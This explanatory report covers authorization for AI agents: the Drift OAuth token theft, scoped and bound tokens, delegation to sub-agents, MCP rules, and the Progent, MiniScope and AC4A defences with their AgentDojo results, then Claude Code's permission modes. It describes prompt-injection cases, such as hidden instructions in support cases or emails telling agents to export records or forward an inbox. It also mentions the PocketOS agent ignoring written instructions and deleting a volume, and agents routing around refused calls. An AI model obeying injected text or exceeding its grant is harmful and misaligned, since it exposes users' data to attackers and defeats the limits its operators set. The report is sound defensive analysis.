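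The attackers also tried a Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, an identity software company. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says the attempt failed because the account accepts connections only from approved network addresses. This is fairly good evidence that the restriction works, since it is a Salesforce feature and not an Okta product. Setting up such restrictions takes a lot of work, because companies have to configure them by hand with help from every vendor in the chain, according to CyberScoop, a security news site. Okta says many services don't offer them at all.

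A similar theft happened in June 2026 at Klue, a market intelligence platform. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), the attackers got in with a long-unused credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype. They then collected the OAuth tokens that connected Klue to its customers' Salesforce accounts and other services.

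### Scopes, lifetimes and bound tokens

An application can request only the OAuth scopes that its Salesforce registration allows, according to Salesforce's *Scope Parameter Values*. But scopes can be very coarse. The support software vendor Pylon asks for `api`, `refresh_token` and `offline_access`, none of which specifies a type of record. The permissions of the Salesforce user who authorizes the connection set finer limits. Pylon's *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?* suggests a dedicated user who can create, read and edit accounts and contacts, but can only read user and organization records. A thief with a token from this setup could still copy every contact, but not the support cases.

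Drift's email integration shows how a narrow grant can limit the damage from stolen tokens. The attackers also stole tokens for this integration, but according to Larsen and colleagues, they could reach only the few Google mailboxes specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same companies.

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works. Services often issue a short-lived access token along with a refresh token, which the program uses to get the next access token. In Drift's *Authentication and Scopes*, which covers access to Drift's own data, the access token lasts two hours. The thieves in August 2025 also had refresh tokens for the customers' systems, so they could keep renewing their access. They may not have needed to, because the final export from Cloudflare took just over three minutes.

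Another defense is to bind a token to its holder. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a program uses a secret key to prove with each request that the token was issued to it. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. Okta argues that this would have addressed the central problem in the Drift case. It might have, but the attackers were inside Drift's cloud environment and could probably have taken the keys too if Drift had stored them there in readable form. Binding is much stronger when the key is kept in hardware, or in a separate service that uses the key without revealing it.

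None of these measures records for whom a program is acting. Token exchange, standardized as RFC 8693, can. An agent gives its current token to the authorization server and requests a new one for the next service. The new token can name the user, the agent acting for them, and any earlier agents in the chain. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, rate the standard as fully able to record such a chain but only partly able to ensure that access narrows along it. They consider capability tokens such as macaroons better suited to narrowing access. Any holder can add restrictions to these tokens, but nobody can remove them.

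### Passing a task to a sub-agent

Large tasks are often split up, with a main agent giving parts of the work to sub-agents. If P is the set of permissions the main agent has and N the set the subtask needs, the sub-agent should get

P′ = P ∩ N

The sub-agent can then never have a permission that the main agent lacks. The same rule applies if the sub-agent passes work to another agent, so access never grows along the chain. Surapani and colleagues also place the company that runs the agents in this chain, between the user and the main agent, because the company may prohibit things the user is allowed to request.

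In an invented example, Ines, who manages customer accounts at a software company, asks an agent to summarize the open support cases of a customer, Harbour Foods, and email her the summary. The main agent has a sub-agent read the cases. The last column of the table shows a common shortcut, in which the main agent receives Ines's token and passes it unchanged to the sub-agent.

| Permission | Ines | Main agent | Sub-agent with narrowed access | Sub-agent that inherits everything |
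|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_case` | All customers | Harbour Foods | Harbour Foods | All customers |
| `read_account` | All customers | Harbour Foods | None | All customers |
| `edit_account` | All customers | None | None | All customers |
| `export_cases` | All customers | None | None | All customers |
| `send_email` | Anyone | Ines only | None | Anyone |

Customers write the text of support cases, so an attacker could open a case containing a hidden instruction to export every case and email the file to an outside address. If the sub-agent has inherited all of Ines's permissions, it can do both. Each service would check the token and allow the action because Ines is permitted to do it. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with the sub-agent two steps removed from Ines, whose authority it uses.

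With narrowed access, the services would refuse the export and the email. The sub-agent could still do some harm by copying the attacker's instruction into its summary, which the main agent then reads. If the main agent follows the instruction, its own limits apply, and it can email nobody but Ines. If only the sub-agents' access were narrowed, the attacker could still act through the main agent.

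The rule also doesn't ensure that N is small. If the main agent's model decides what the subtask needs, a hijacked model can hand over all of P, but no more than that if software outside the model checks the request. A main agent that hasn't been hijacked can also grant too little. If the sub-agent needs Harbour Foods' contract terms to tell which cases are urgent, it has to request `read_account` from the main agent, which can pass it on without involving Ines.

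Agents can also exceed a limit together even when each stays within its own. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one, so the company ends up with two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record of the allowance, and each has to check and reserve its part in a single step so that they can't both claim the last item. Retries can also lead to duplicate orders. A service can recognize a repeated order if it has the same identifier, but an agent that gets no reply may split the order or switch to another tool, and then the identifier no longer matches.

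### What the Model Context Protocol leaves to the service

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its authorization rules affect how authority passes between agents in practice. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), a protected tool server accepts OAuth tokens, and the program connecting to it acts on behalf of the data's owner. The specification leaves the internal design of the authorization server, which issues those tokens, to its operator.

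The July 2026 revision mostly tightened how a program checks which authorization server it is dealing with. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, a program must now check the server's identity when a response includes it, and must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. Dantuluri and Sundi note that each token is also valid for only one tool server. If Ines's agent connects to a calendar server and a payroll server, a malicious calendar server can't use the token it receives to read salaries.

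The Model Context Protocol gives less guidance on how much access a token should carry. Under a draft of its rules, programs should request only the scopes they need and ask for more later. But if the server doesn't indicate which scopes a request needs, the program asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain the minimum for basic use, but if a server lists every scope it supports, programs will request them all. The server also determines what each scope means, such as whether "read cases" covers one customer or all of them, and whether to check the details of a call.

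The protocol does not reduce access when one agent passes work to another, according to Dantuluri and Sundi. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the previous version, also made authorization optional and covered only connections over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. It did not cover the other means by which servers on the same machine as the agent often communicate.

Better delegation rules would not protect a server that doesn't check who is calling. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which examined 7,973 live servers and found that over 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 servers with OAuth that it tested had at least one flaw.

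### Testing permissions against a hijacked model

Dantuluri and Sundi's own study assumes that an attacker completely controls the model's output. A system passes only if the agent still can't exceed its delegated authority, can't use a stolen credential from another machine, and leaves a record of who authorized each action.

The study considers four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through injected text, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. From these it derives eight requirements. Authority must be traceable to a person and shrink at each step. Credentials must be bound to their holder and short-lived, their keys must change regularly, and revocation must reach the places where calls are checked. The system must keep a tamper-evident log, and software outside the model must make every decision.

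Dantuluri and Sundi first built a system that passes one broad token to every agent and lets the model decide what is allowed. All four attacks succeeded, as the design guaranteed. Their comparison of existing software is more informative. They ran LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three met any of the eight requirements, though Dantuluri and Sundi note that none claims to be an authorization system. Developers can add these controls themselves, but only if they know the controls are missing.

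The paper assessed MCP from its specification and found that it fully met only the requirement for short-lived tokens, though it partly met some others. Two of the paper's tables disagree on whether MCP helps with changing keys, revocation and logging, so those details are less certain. None of the nine standards the paper reviewed, including OAuth and token exchange, covered all eight requirements. The paper suggests that the necessary parts exist but that nobody has combined them in a standard way for agents that delegate to other agents.

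The proposed solution is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Each time an agent delegates, the broker issues a new token that has narrower permissions, is short-lived and is bound to the receiving agent. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token without calling a model. In tests, the broker blocked the four attacks, withstood 11 attempts to break its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the delay is negligible, but a company would still have to run the broker and give every agent an identity.

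In 2,000 simulated delegations, with 8,100 possible actions in the environment, a compromised sub-agent with an inherited token could reach all 8,100, while one behind the broker could reach 1.5 on average. The 1.5 average mainly reflects the size of the simulated subtasks, since the broker permits exactly what the token lists. The more useful finding is that this average stays the same as a company adds systems, whereas the reach of an inherited token grows with each one. The simulation gave each sub-agent the right permissions from the start, so it doesn't show whether software or people could choose them correctly for real work.

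The claim to have blocked the confused deputy is also only partly true. The broker stops an agent from exceeding its grant, but an attacker who wants something within the grant can still get it. If Ines's main agent could email customers, the broker would let it send them a message that an attacker had written.

The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. They tested the broker without a live model and haven't yet connected it to the frameworks they criticize. They report that it failed one test, as expected, when an attacker who could impersonate an agent was able to use that agent's token. The Drift attackers were inside the vendor's own environment, so they might have been in roughly the same position. Narrow tokens would still have reduced what they could take.

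### What withdrawing a grant can stop

Suppose Ines cancels her request while the agents are working. In Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, revoking her grant also invalidates every token derived from it, so the sub-agent's next call fails. If tokens aren't tied to the grant in this way, a sub-agent may carry on if it has its own credential or if a service checks its token only for validity and expiry. If the sub-agent also works for someone else, shutting it down would interrupt that person's task. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, VERA, that instead removes only the link between the two agents. The sub-agent keeps its access as long as another valid chain of authority leads to it.

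Whether revocation stops a queued action depends on when the service checks the grant. If the agent has scheduled an email for the next morning, a mail service that checks again before sending can stop it, but one that checked only at scheduling will send it. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the service has already accepted. Someone has to ask the service to cancel it. If the connection failed before the service replied, the company may not know whether the action happened. Revocation prevents another attempt, but the company still has to find out whether the first one succeeded, and until then it should assume that the money or allowance may have been spent.

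Revoking a token does not recover data that has already been copied. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August 2025, three days after the attackers exported Cloudflare's cases. In January 2026, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed that it had faced extortion demands, which reporters linked to data from the Drift theft, according to IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026). A security executive told IT Brew that other secrets the attackers appeared to have found would keep working until each customer replaced them.

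Legitimate copies of data also remain after access is revoked. When Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, Salesloft assured customers that its AI agents would continue to work with the data they had already synchronized. That helped in this case, but if a customer had cut the connection because the agents shouldn't have its data, the agents would still have had it. A company that wants the copies gone needs a way to find and delete them, as well as a way to revoke tokens.

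Revocation was also uneven and disruptive. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those themselves. Salesforce kept Salesloft's main platform disconnected too, although investigators had found no sign of misuse there. During that time, sales activity didn't reach customers' records and some automated rules stopped. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September. A vendor that could revoke access one customer or one function at a time would have had less reason to stop everything, at least once it knew which tokens were safe.

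### Short lifetimes and long tasks

Revocation works only after someone notices a problem, and the Drift attackers had been exporting data for well over a week before Salesloft acted. The best argument for short-lived tokens is that they expire even if nobody notices anything wrong.

But long tasks need many short-lived tokens. With 15-minute tokens, the shortest lifetime that AWS recommends for a task, a six-hour job needs 24 tokens and 23 renewals. If each renewal had a 0.1% chance of failing, about 2.3% of these jobs would have at least one failed renewal, compared with 0.5% for one-hour tokens. The software can usually retry. A renewal that needs Ines's approval is a more serious problem if she has gone home, because the agent may then stop with half the records updated.

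Automatic renewal avoids this, but whatever renews the token has lasting access. If the agent stores the refresh token next to the access token, as programs often do, a thief can take both, and the access token's short lifetime then gives little protection. A separate service can handle renewal more safely if it never gives the agent the refresh token and checks each time that the task is still open and the grant still valid. Ines could approve the six-hour job once, with a fixed end time, and the service would renew the agent's access until then.

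An integration like Drift's runs indefinitely, so its access has to keep renewing or the chatbot stops working. Short token lifetimes don't help much unless the renewal credential is harder to steal than the tokens. Limits on which records the integration can read, and from which addresses, seem more valuable. For payments and deletions, even 15 minutes is a long time for a withdrawn grant to keep working, so it is worth having the service recheck the grant on each call. That adds a short delay to these calls, and they fail if the authorization server is down.

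## Progent, MiniScope and AC4A: fitting permissions to a task

An AWS session policy can limit an agent to a single task, but someone has to write it. Progent, MiniScope and AC4A are research systems that automate parts of this work. All three match permissions to the agent's task and use software outside the model to refuse tool calls that exceed those permissions.

A role set in advance has to cover every task the agent might get, so it is too broad for any one of them. If an accounting agent checks invoices on most days and pays suppliers on Fridays, its role lets it make payments all week. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan describes this as typical of companies and proposes keeping the role as an upper limit. Software would classify each task and grant only the permissions the task needs within that limit, and further rules would prohibit dangerous combinations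 of permissions.

A single permission can also be too broad. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to send $100 to Bob. OAuth would typically let the agent transfer any amount to anyone. Fitting permissions to a task therefore means limiting the arguments of each call as well as the choice of tools.

### Progent: rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call an agent makes against a set of rules before it runs. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments. Progent refuses a call if a `forbid` rule matches it or if no rule matches. Administrators write similar Cedar rules for AgentCore gateways, but Progent has a language model write new rules for each request.

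In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says.

1. The model reads the request and writes a rule that allows the agent to search for that email and nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes rules for reading emails, looking up the Slack account and sending a Slack message.
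3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, and the model narrows the message rule to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent refuses the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

After step 3, the rules look like this in simplified form:

```
allow search_emails   when sender = "alice@gmail.com"
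                       and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg  when to = "alice"
```

The permissions added in step 2 come from the text of an email, which an attacker could have written. Progent therefore treats additions differently from restrictions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

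A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that tests logical statements, looks for any call that P′ would allow but P would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. The company can have a person decide, refuse all such changes, accept them all, or set different rules for different tools. This check is a good example of what Christodorescu and colleagues argue for, which is rules formal enough for software to work out how each change affects the agent's access.

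Between approvals, the agent's access can only shrink. But this guarantee doesn't make the initial rules narrow, and it depends on whoever approves additions to them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to loosen its limits. That can happen if the company accepts all additions automatically, or if a person approves one without noticing that it came from the hostile text.

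Companies can also add permanent rules, which Progent checks before the rules for the task. A task's rules can't override a permanent `forbid` rule or narrow a permanent `allow` rule. Because a permanent `allow` rule only grants permissions, a company that wants to limit what any task can be permitted to do has to write that limit as permanent `forbid` rules.

Even the narrow rules in the example let the agent send Alice any text, so an instruction hidden in an email could still change what the summary says. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from what Progent is meant to prevent.

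### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish, instead of having a model write the rules. Each scope covers a set of operations. The agent first submits a plan listing the operations it intends to use. MiniScope then finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan and asks the user for any the agent doesn't already have. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it.

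MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. It checks each call against the granted permissions, so the agent can't submit a harmless plan and then carry out a different one with wider access.

To find the smallest set, MiniScope gives each scope s a cost c(s), which is the number of operations it allows. It then chooses the set S that minimizes

Σ c(s), summed over the scopes s in S

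while ensuring that at least one scope in S allows each operation in the plan. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a worse answer. Suppose a plan has two operations. Either scope A, which covers 5 operations, or scope B, which covers 6, would allow the first, but only B would allow the second. Choosing separately would give the agent both scopes at a cost of 11, when B alone would be enough at a cost of 6. This kind of overlap is common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have several possible routes to authorization.

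The calculation is exact, but the cost is a crude measure of risk. A scope that allows five ways of reading a calendar has a higher cost than one that only allows deleting it. The measure also ignores how much data a scope exposes. Google has one scope for reading all events and another for reading only public events, but the public one covers more operations, so MiniScope treats it as broader. For an operation that both scopes allow, the solver would choose the scope that exposes private events. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different cost, but someone then has to decide how to weigh reads against deletions.

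There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. If one set lets the agent read contacts and another lets it read files, neither contains the other, and the better choice depends on what the user would rather expose. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its costs to choose among such sets, and that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best answer is unique.

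Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although the connector offered only reading. This seems the most immediately useful result in the paper, because a vendor could fix such a connector without making users approve anything new.

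### AC4A: permissions on parts of a calendar

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to data instead of tools. An application arranges its data as a tree, and a permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as reading, writing or creating. A calendar's tree could have years, months and days:

```
Year(2026)
├── Month(June)
│   └── Day(29)
└── Month(July)
```

In one of Sharma and Grossman's demonstrations, the agent's only permission is to read June, which includes permission to read every day in that month.

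| Request | Permission needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Check availability in June 2026 | Read June 2026 | Allowed |
| Check availability in July 2026 | Read July 2026 | Refused |
| Add an event on 29 June 2026 | Create on 29 June 2026 | Refused |

In AC4A, the application's developer supplies code that uses a call's arguments to work out which permissions the call needs. A second piece of code subtracts the permissions the agent has from those the call needs, and AC4A allows the call only if none remain. Otherwise, the user can see which permissions are missing.

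In AC4A, the same permission applies however the agent reaches the calendar. With Progent, a company would need to write the June limit into the rules for every calendar tool. AC4A can also enforce the limit when the agent uses a web browser, by covering the parts of a page that the agent may not see. But anything the page's configuration file does not list stays visible, so an incomplete file can expose data.

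Users can set permissions by hand or describe them in ordinary language for a model to translate. When AC4A refuses a call, the agent can ask the user for access or look for a way around the restricted data. A model can also propose the missing permission for the user to approve. In a fourth setting, called YOLO, the model grants the permission itself and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this isn't secure at all, although it leaves a log.

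### When the permissions don't fit

All three systems rely on someone or something to describe the task's needs correctly.

| System | Source of the limits | If they are too broad | If they are too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model reading the request, plus any permanent company rules | The agent can make unnecessary calls without a prompt | The agent tries another way, or the model proposes an addition |
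| MiniScope | The service's scopes and the agent's plan, with the user's approval | The agent can misuse anything within a granted scope | The agent makes a new plan or returns to the user |
| AC4A | The user or a model, using a developer's description of the application | The excess access lasts until someone removes it | The agent asks for access or avoids the data |

Permissions that are too narrow are easier to find because the agent receives an error. Excess access may go unnoticed until the agent misuses it. AC4A's permissions do not expire, so if a user lets an agent change one calendar event, the agent could later delete another event scheduled for the same day.

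The developer's code can be wrong too. Suppose an agent requests the events from 1 January to 15 February 2026. The code can require permission for exactly those 46 days or for two whole months, in which case the user must grant 13 more days than necessary. If it mistakenly requires permission only for January, AC4A will let the agent read half of February without permission. Sharma and Grossman consider the need to write and maintain these descriptions the system's most significant practical limitation.

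MiniScope calculates permissions from the agent's plan, which may already contain an attacker's instruction. In one example, the user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that the plan needs full access to Gmail. The user has to notice that this is more access than a reply should need. If the user refuses, the email is not deleted, but the agent stops without sending the reply.

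A model that reads the user's request before seeing any emails is less exposed to this. But requests are often vague, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can still lead software to derive broader permissions than the user intended. This could happen if the user pastes text from a web page into the request.

### Choosing the plan

MiniScope minimizes the access for a given plan, but another plan for the same task may need less. If the agent in Zhou and Zhang's report example submits the plan that uses a hosted analysis service, MiniScope will find the smallest set of scopes for that plan. The user won't see that processing the records locally would have needed less access.

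Zhou and Zhang conclude that choosing the plan is part of limiting access. An agent may need to explore before it finds a plan that fits its existing permissions, because it often can't compare plans until it has seen which records exist. They suggest authorizing a limited look at the data first and treating any further access as a separate request.

Sometimes neither plan clearly needs less access. One may read a sensitive local file, while the other sends less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the user the acceptable plans and their tradeoffs instead of reducing them to one score. This is sensible for important decisions, but users who have to compare plans for every report might prefer to write the reports themselves.

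Progent and AC4A can affect the choice of plan indirectly. Progent's refusal message includes an instruction to try other tools or arguments, and AC4A's Skip setting has the agent suggest a way around the restricted data. If the rules don't allow the hosted service, the agent may switch to processing the records locally. This happens only after a refusal, so if the rules already allow the hosted service, neither system encourages the agent to look for a less intrusive plan.

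### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as adjusting a rent payment, with an attacker's instructions hidden in the data that tools return. It records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attack. A second benchmark, ASB, covers ten other scenarios.

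| Test | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o agent | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 agent | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB, GPT-4o agent | 70.3% | 3.9% |

GPT-4o also wrote the rules in all these tests. Shi and colleagues report that Progent had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. When they had other models write the rules, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent still stayed below 5%.

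The solver's guarantee contributed little to these results, because Shi and colleagues automatically accepted every addition to the rules to simulate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore mostly show that models can write good rules. Even the first set of rules, without later updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules and every addition, but the test assumed that the reviewer would recognize a malicious address.

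The AgentDojo test also permanently allowed non-sensitive tools that only read data. This probably helped agents complete their tasks, but it makes the test weaker evidence of how well permissions can limit what an agent reads. That is a substantial omission for a company worried about a theft like the one involving Drift.

The benefit also depends on the agent's model. Progent lowered the attack success rate by about 39 percentage points with GPT-4o, but only about 6 with Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks. The smaller reduction is still useful because an attacker can try many times.

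Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests they generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared its solver with language models that chose scopes themselves. Commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the best choice 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. The best choice here is the one that scores lowest on MiniScope's own measure, so the results show that models are unreliable at a well-defined calculation, but not that the solver's choices are safer. The study did not measure attack success or task completion.

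The solver is also much faster than having GPT-5 choose the scopes. On tasks involving several applications, MiniScope increased the average time from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds, while GPT-5 increased it to 20.5 seconds. The paper gives MiniScope's delay across all the tests as 1–6% in one summary and 1–7% in another, excluding the time users took to answer prompts. Shi and colleagues do not report how much delay Progent adds. It has a model write rules at the start and sometimes again during the task, and those model calls probably take much longer than the checks.

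Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with GPT-5.4-mini on a game and on a flight booking using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked and allowed the calls it was supposed to. Two demonstrations can show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would interfere with ordinary tasks.

### Testing the calls that agents didn't make

An attack in AgentDojo can fail because the agent ignores it, even if the permissions would have allowed it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the permissions directly. Using AgentDojo's 97 tasks, it recorded whether Progent, AC4A and other systems allowed thousands of calls, some necessary for the task and some not. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 wrote the rules, and both are newer than the models Shi and colleagues used. The study did not include MiniScope.

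The main score is the share of unnecessary calls that a system allows, weighted by the harm they could do. A reversible read weighs 1, and an irreversible payment weighs 27. Suppose a task has three unnecessary reads and one unnecessary payment, for a total weight of 30. A system that allows the reads but blocks the payment scores 10%, while one that allows only the payment scores 90%.

| Result | Progent | AC4A |
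|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm (Sonnet 5) | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| Necessary calls allowed, average per task (Sonnet 5) | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| Tasks completed without the system | 87.6% | 85.6% |
| Tasks completed with the system (Sonnet 5) | 87.6% | 50.5% |
| Tasks completed with the system (Haiku 4.5) | 82.5% | 39.2% |

The two systems allowed similar amounts of unnecessary access, but AC4A prevented the agent from finishing about a third of the tasks. Sharma and colleagues had no obvious reason to make AC4A look bad, since the study's first author also helped create it. A model wrote AC4A's permissions once, from the request alone, before the agent knew what the task involved. The result is therefore strong evidence against guessing all the permissions at the start, but weaker evidence against AC4A itself, because a user could presumably have let the agent finish some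 of those tasks by adding the missing permissions.

Progent's rule updates helped by limiting tools to the particular files or accounts the agent had just found. When Sharma and colleagues froze the first set of rules, the share of unnecessary calls allowed rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls allowed barely changed.

Progent still left significant gaps. In one task, the agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct change, but would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to 12,000, zero or 0.01. With Sonnet 5, AC4A allowed the same wrong amounts. With Haiku 4.5, it blocked all of them but also blocked the correct amount.

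A list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, scored 35.5%. Rules written from the benchmark's own solutions scored 0.2%. Both systems do much better than a list of tools alone, but a lot of the access they still allow is unnecessary.

The small difference between their scores isn't meaningful, because AC4A's score alone ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% when Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with identical input. Between runs, 7–9% of its decisions changed, so a company could approve an agent's permissions after a successful trial and get different permissions for the same request the next day. AgentDojo's checks could confirm only 27% of the judgments about which calls are unnecessary, and the rest depend on the study's own assessment. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 are not the strongest models available in December 2026, and better ones may write better rules.

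### Refusals, users and company systems

Task completion rates can hide wrongful refusals. When Sonnet 5 wrote the rules, Progent refused at least one necessary call in 22 of the 92 tasks where Sharma and colleagues could check this, yet agents completed as many tasks with Progent as without it. In some of those 22 tasks, the agent probably found another way. The task then still counts as completed, but the workaround takes time and might involve more sensitive data than the refused call.

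Agents also don't always work in the expected order. When Sharma and colleagues included legitimate calls made in a different order, Progent refused 23% of legitimate calls and AC4A refused 31%. Employees who met refusals that often would probably ask for broader permissions, and administrators might agree just to stop the complaints.

There is less evidence about the burden on users. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval on AgentDojo, but one task can involve several changes, so the share of tasks interrupted could be higher. For MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues had a model invent three months of Gmail requests and simulated users with different habits. Depending on the user, 18–60% of requests led to a prompt, so someone making ten requests a day would see about two to six prompts. That is tolerable if people read them, but simulated users can't show whether real people would.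 Software that predicts a user's answers could reduce the number of prompts, but it might predict wrongly.

Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to measure wrongful refusals, user burden, delay and compatibility with company identity systems. Zhou and Zhang would add failures that don't occur in a normal test run, such as when a permission is withdrawn halfway through a task or two agents use the same allowance at once. AgentDojo's simulated bank, for example, doesn't include other employees who might revoke a payment while the agent is preparing it.

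None of the experiments used a working company's systems, where applications differ widely in how finely they divide access. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Slack has 84 scopes for 247 operations, while Google's storage service has 5 for 81. An older internal application may have a single permission for everything, so MiniScope would have no narrower permission to select. The company would have to split that permission into smaller ones or check calls in another way.

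Progent can run as a proxy, which requires no changes to the agent's code, but it then can't check tools built into the agent. With Progent running this way, a coding agent with a built-in command line could still have deleted PocketOS's volume. Developers who have access to the agent's code can add Progent to it to cover built-in tools. MiniScope has to store the user's credentials for every connected service, which would make it as attractive a target for attackers as Drift's store of tokens.

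Noyan's proposal to keep role ceilings seems the safest way for companies to use any of these systems. If a model misread a request to check an invoice and added permission to pay it, a ceiling that excludes payments would still block the payment. An agent that sometimes has to pay invoices needs a higher ceiling, so the company would have to give that work to a separate agent or require approval for each payment.

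## Claude Code: approval prompts, sandboxes and automatic approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files, runs shell commands and fetches web pages on a developer's own machine. It has enough daily users for Anthropic to measure how people respond to permission requests. The tests of Progent and MiniScope could only simulate those responses. Almost all of the measurements are Anthropic's own, and many appeared in posts promoting the features they support.

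Claude Code at first required a person's approval before nearly every change. Anthropic then added a sandbox that made most of the approval prompts unnecessary, and later a second model that handles most of the remaining ones.

### Permission modes and rules

A permission mode determines which actions Claude Code takes without asking. Anthropic documents six.

| Mode | What normally runs without a prompt |
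|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, and commands that only read |
| acceptEdits | Also file edits and common file commands inside the working directory |
| Plan | Research only, with edits blocked until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Whatever a second model approves |
| dontAsk | Only actions approved in advance, with everything else refused |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything |

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports, from a check on 12 November, that interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every subscription plan, while scripts still start in Manual mode. Nobody is there to answer a script's prompts, so Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

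Users and companies can add rules to any mode. An allow rule lets a tool run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. If a company denies all commands that begin with `aws`, a developer can't make an exception by allowing `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Cedar's `forbid` rules take priority in the same way, but Cedar has no equivalent of "ask".

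Claude Code enforces the rules outside the model, unlike the written instructions that the PocketOS agent ignored. But the rules for shell commands are weaker than they look because they match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the way the agent usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program, so it recommends the sandbox for limits that have to hold.

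### Settings that a user cannot override

A company can install its own settings on every developer's machine. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives an example that blocks the agent from reading a project's `.env` file and `secrets` folder, where developers often keep credentials. The example also turns off bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the company's.

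Without that last setting, developers can still add their own rules. Their allow rules can't override a company's deny rule, but their deny rules still apply, because Claude Code combines deny rules from all levels. With the setting on, Claude Code ignores the rules in developers' own settings files, even those stricter than the company's. A company can also turn auto mode off.

Companies can deliver these settings through a web console, device management software or a file on each machine. If a company uses more than one source, Claude Code by default takes most settings from the highest-ranked one and ignores the others without a warning. If an administrator puts one prohibition in the console and another in a file, only the one in the console may work. The `/status` command shows which source is in force, and a separate setting merges the sources. Sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud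 don't read files on the developer's machine, so their settings must come from the console.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

Asking before every change seemed reasonable for a tool used by programmers, who can usually tell what a shell command will do. Amazon's Kiro also asks for authorization by default. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more, appeared within weeks.

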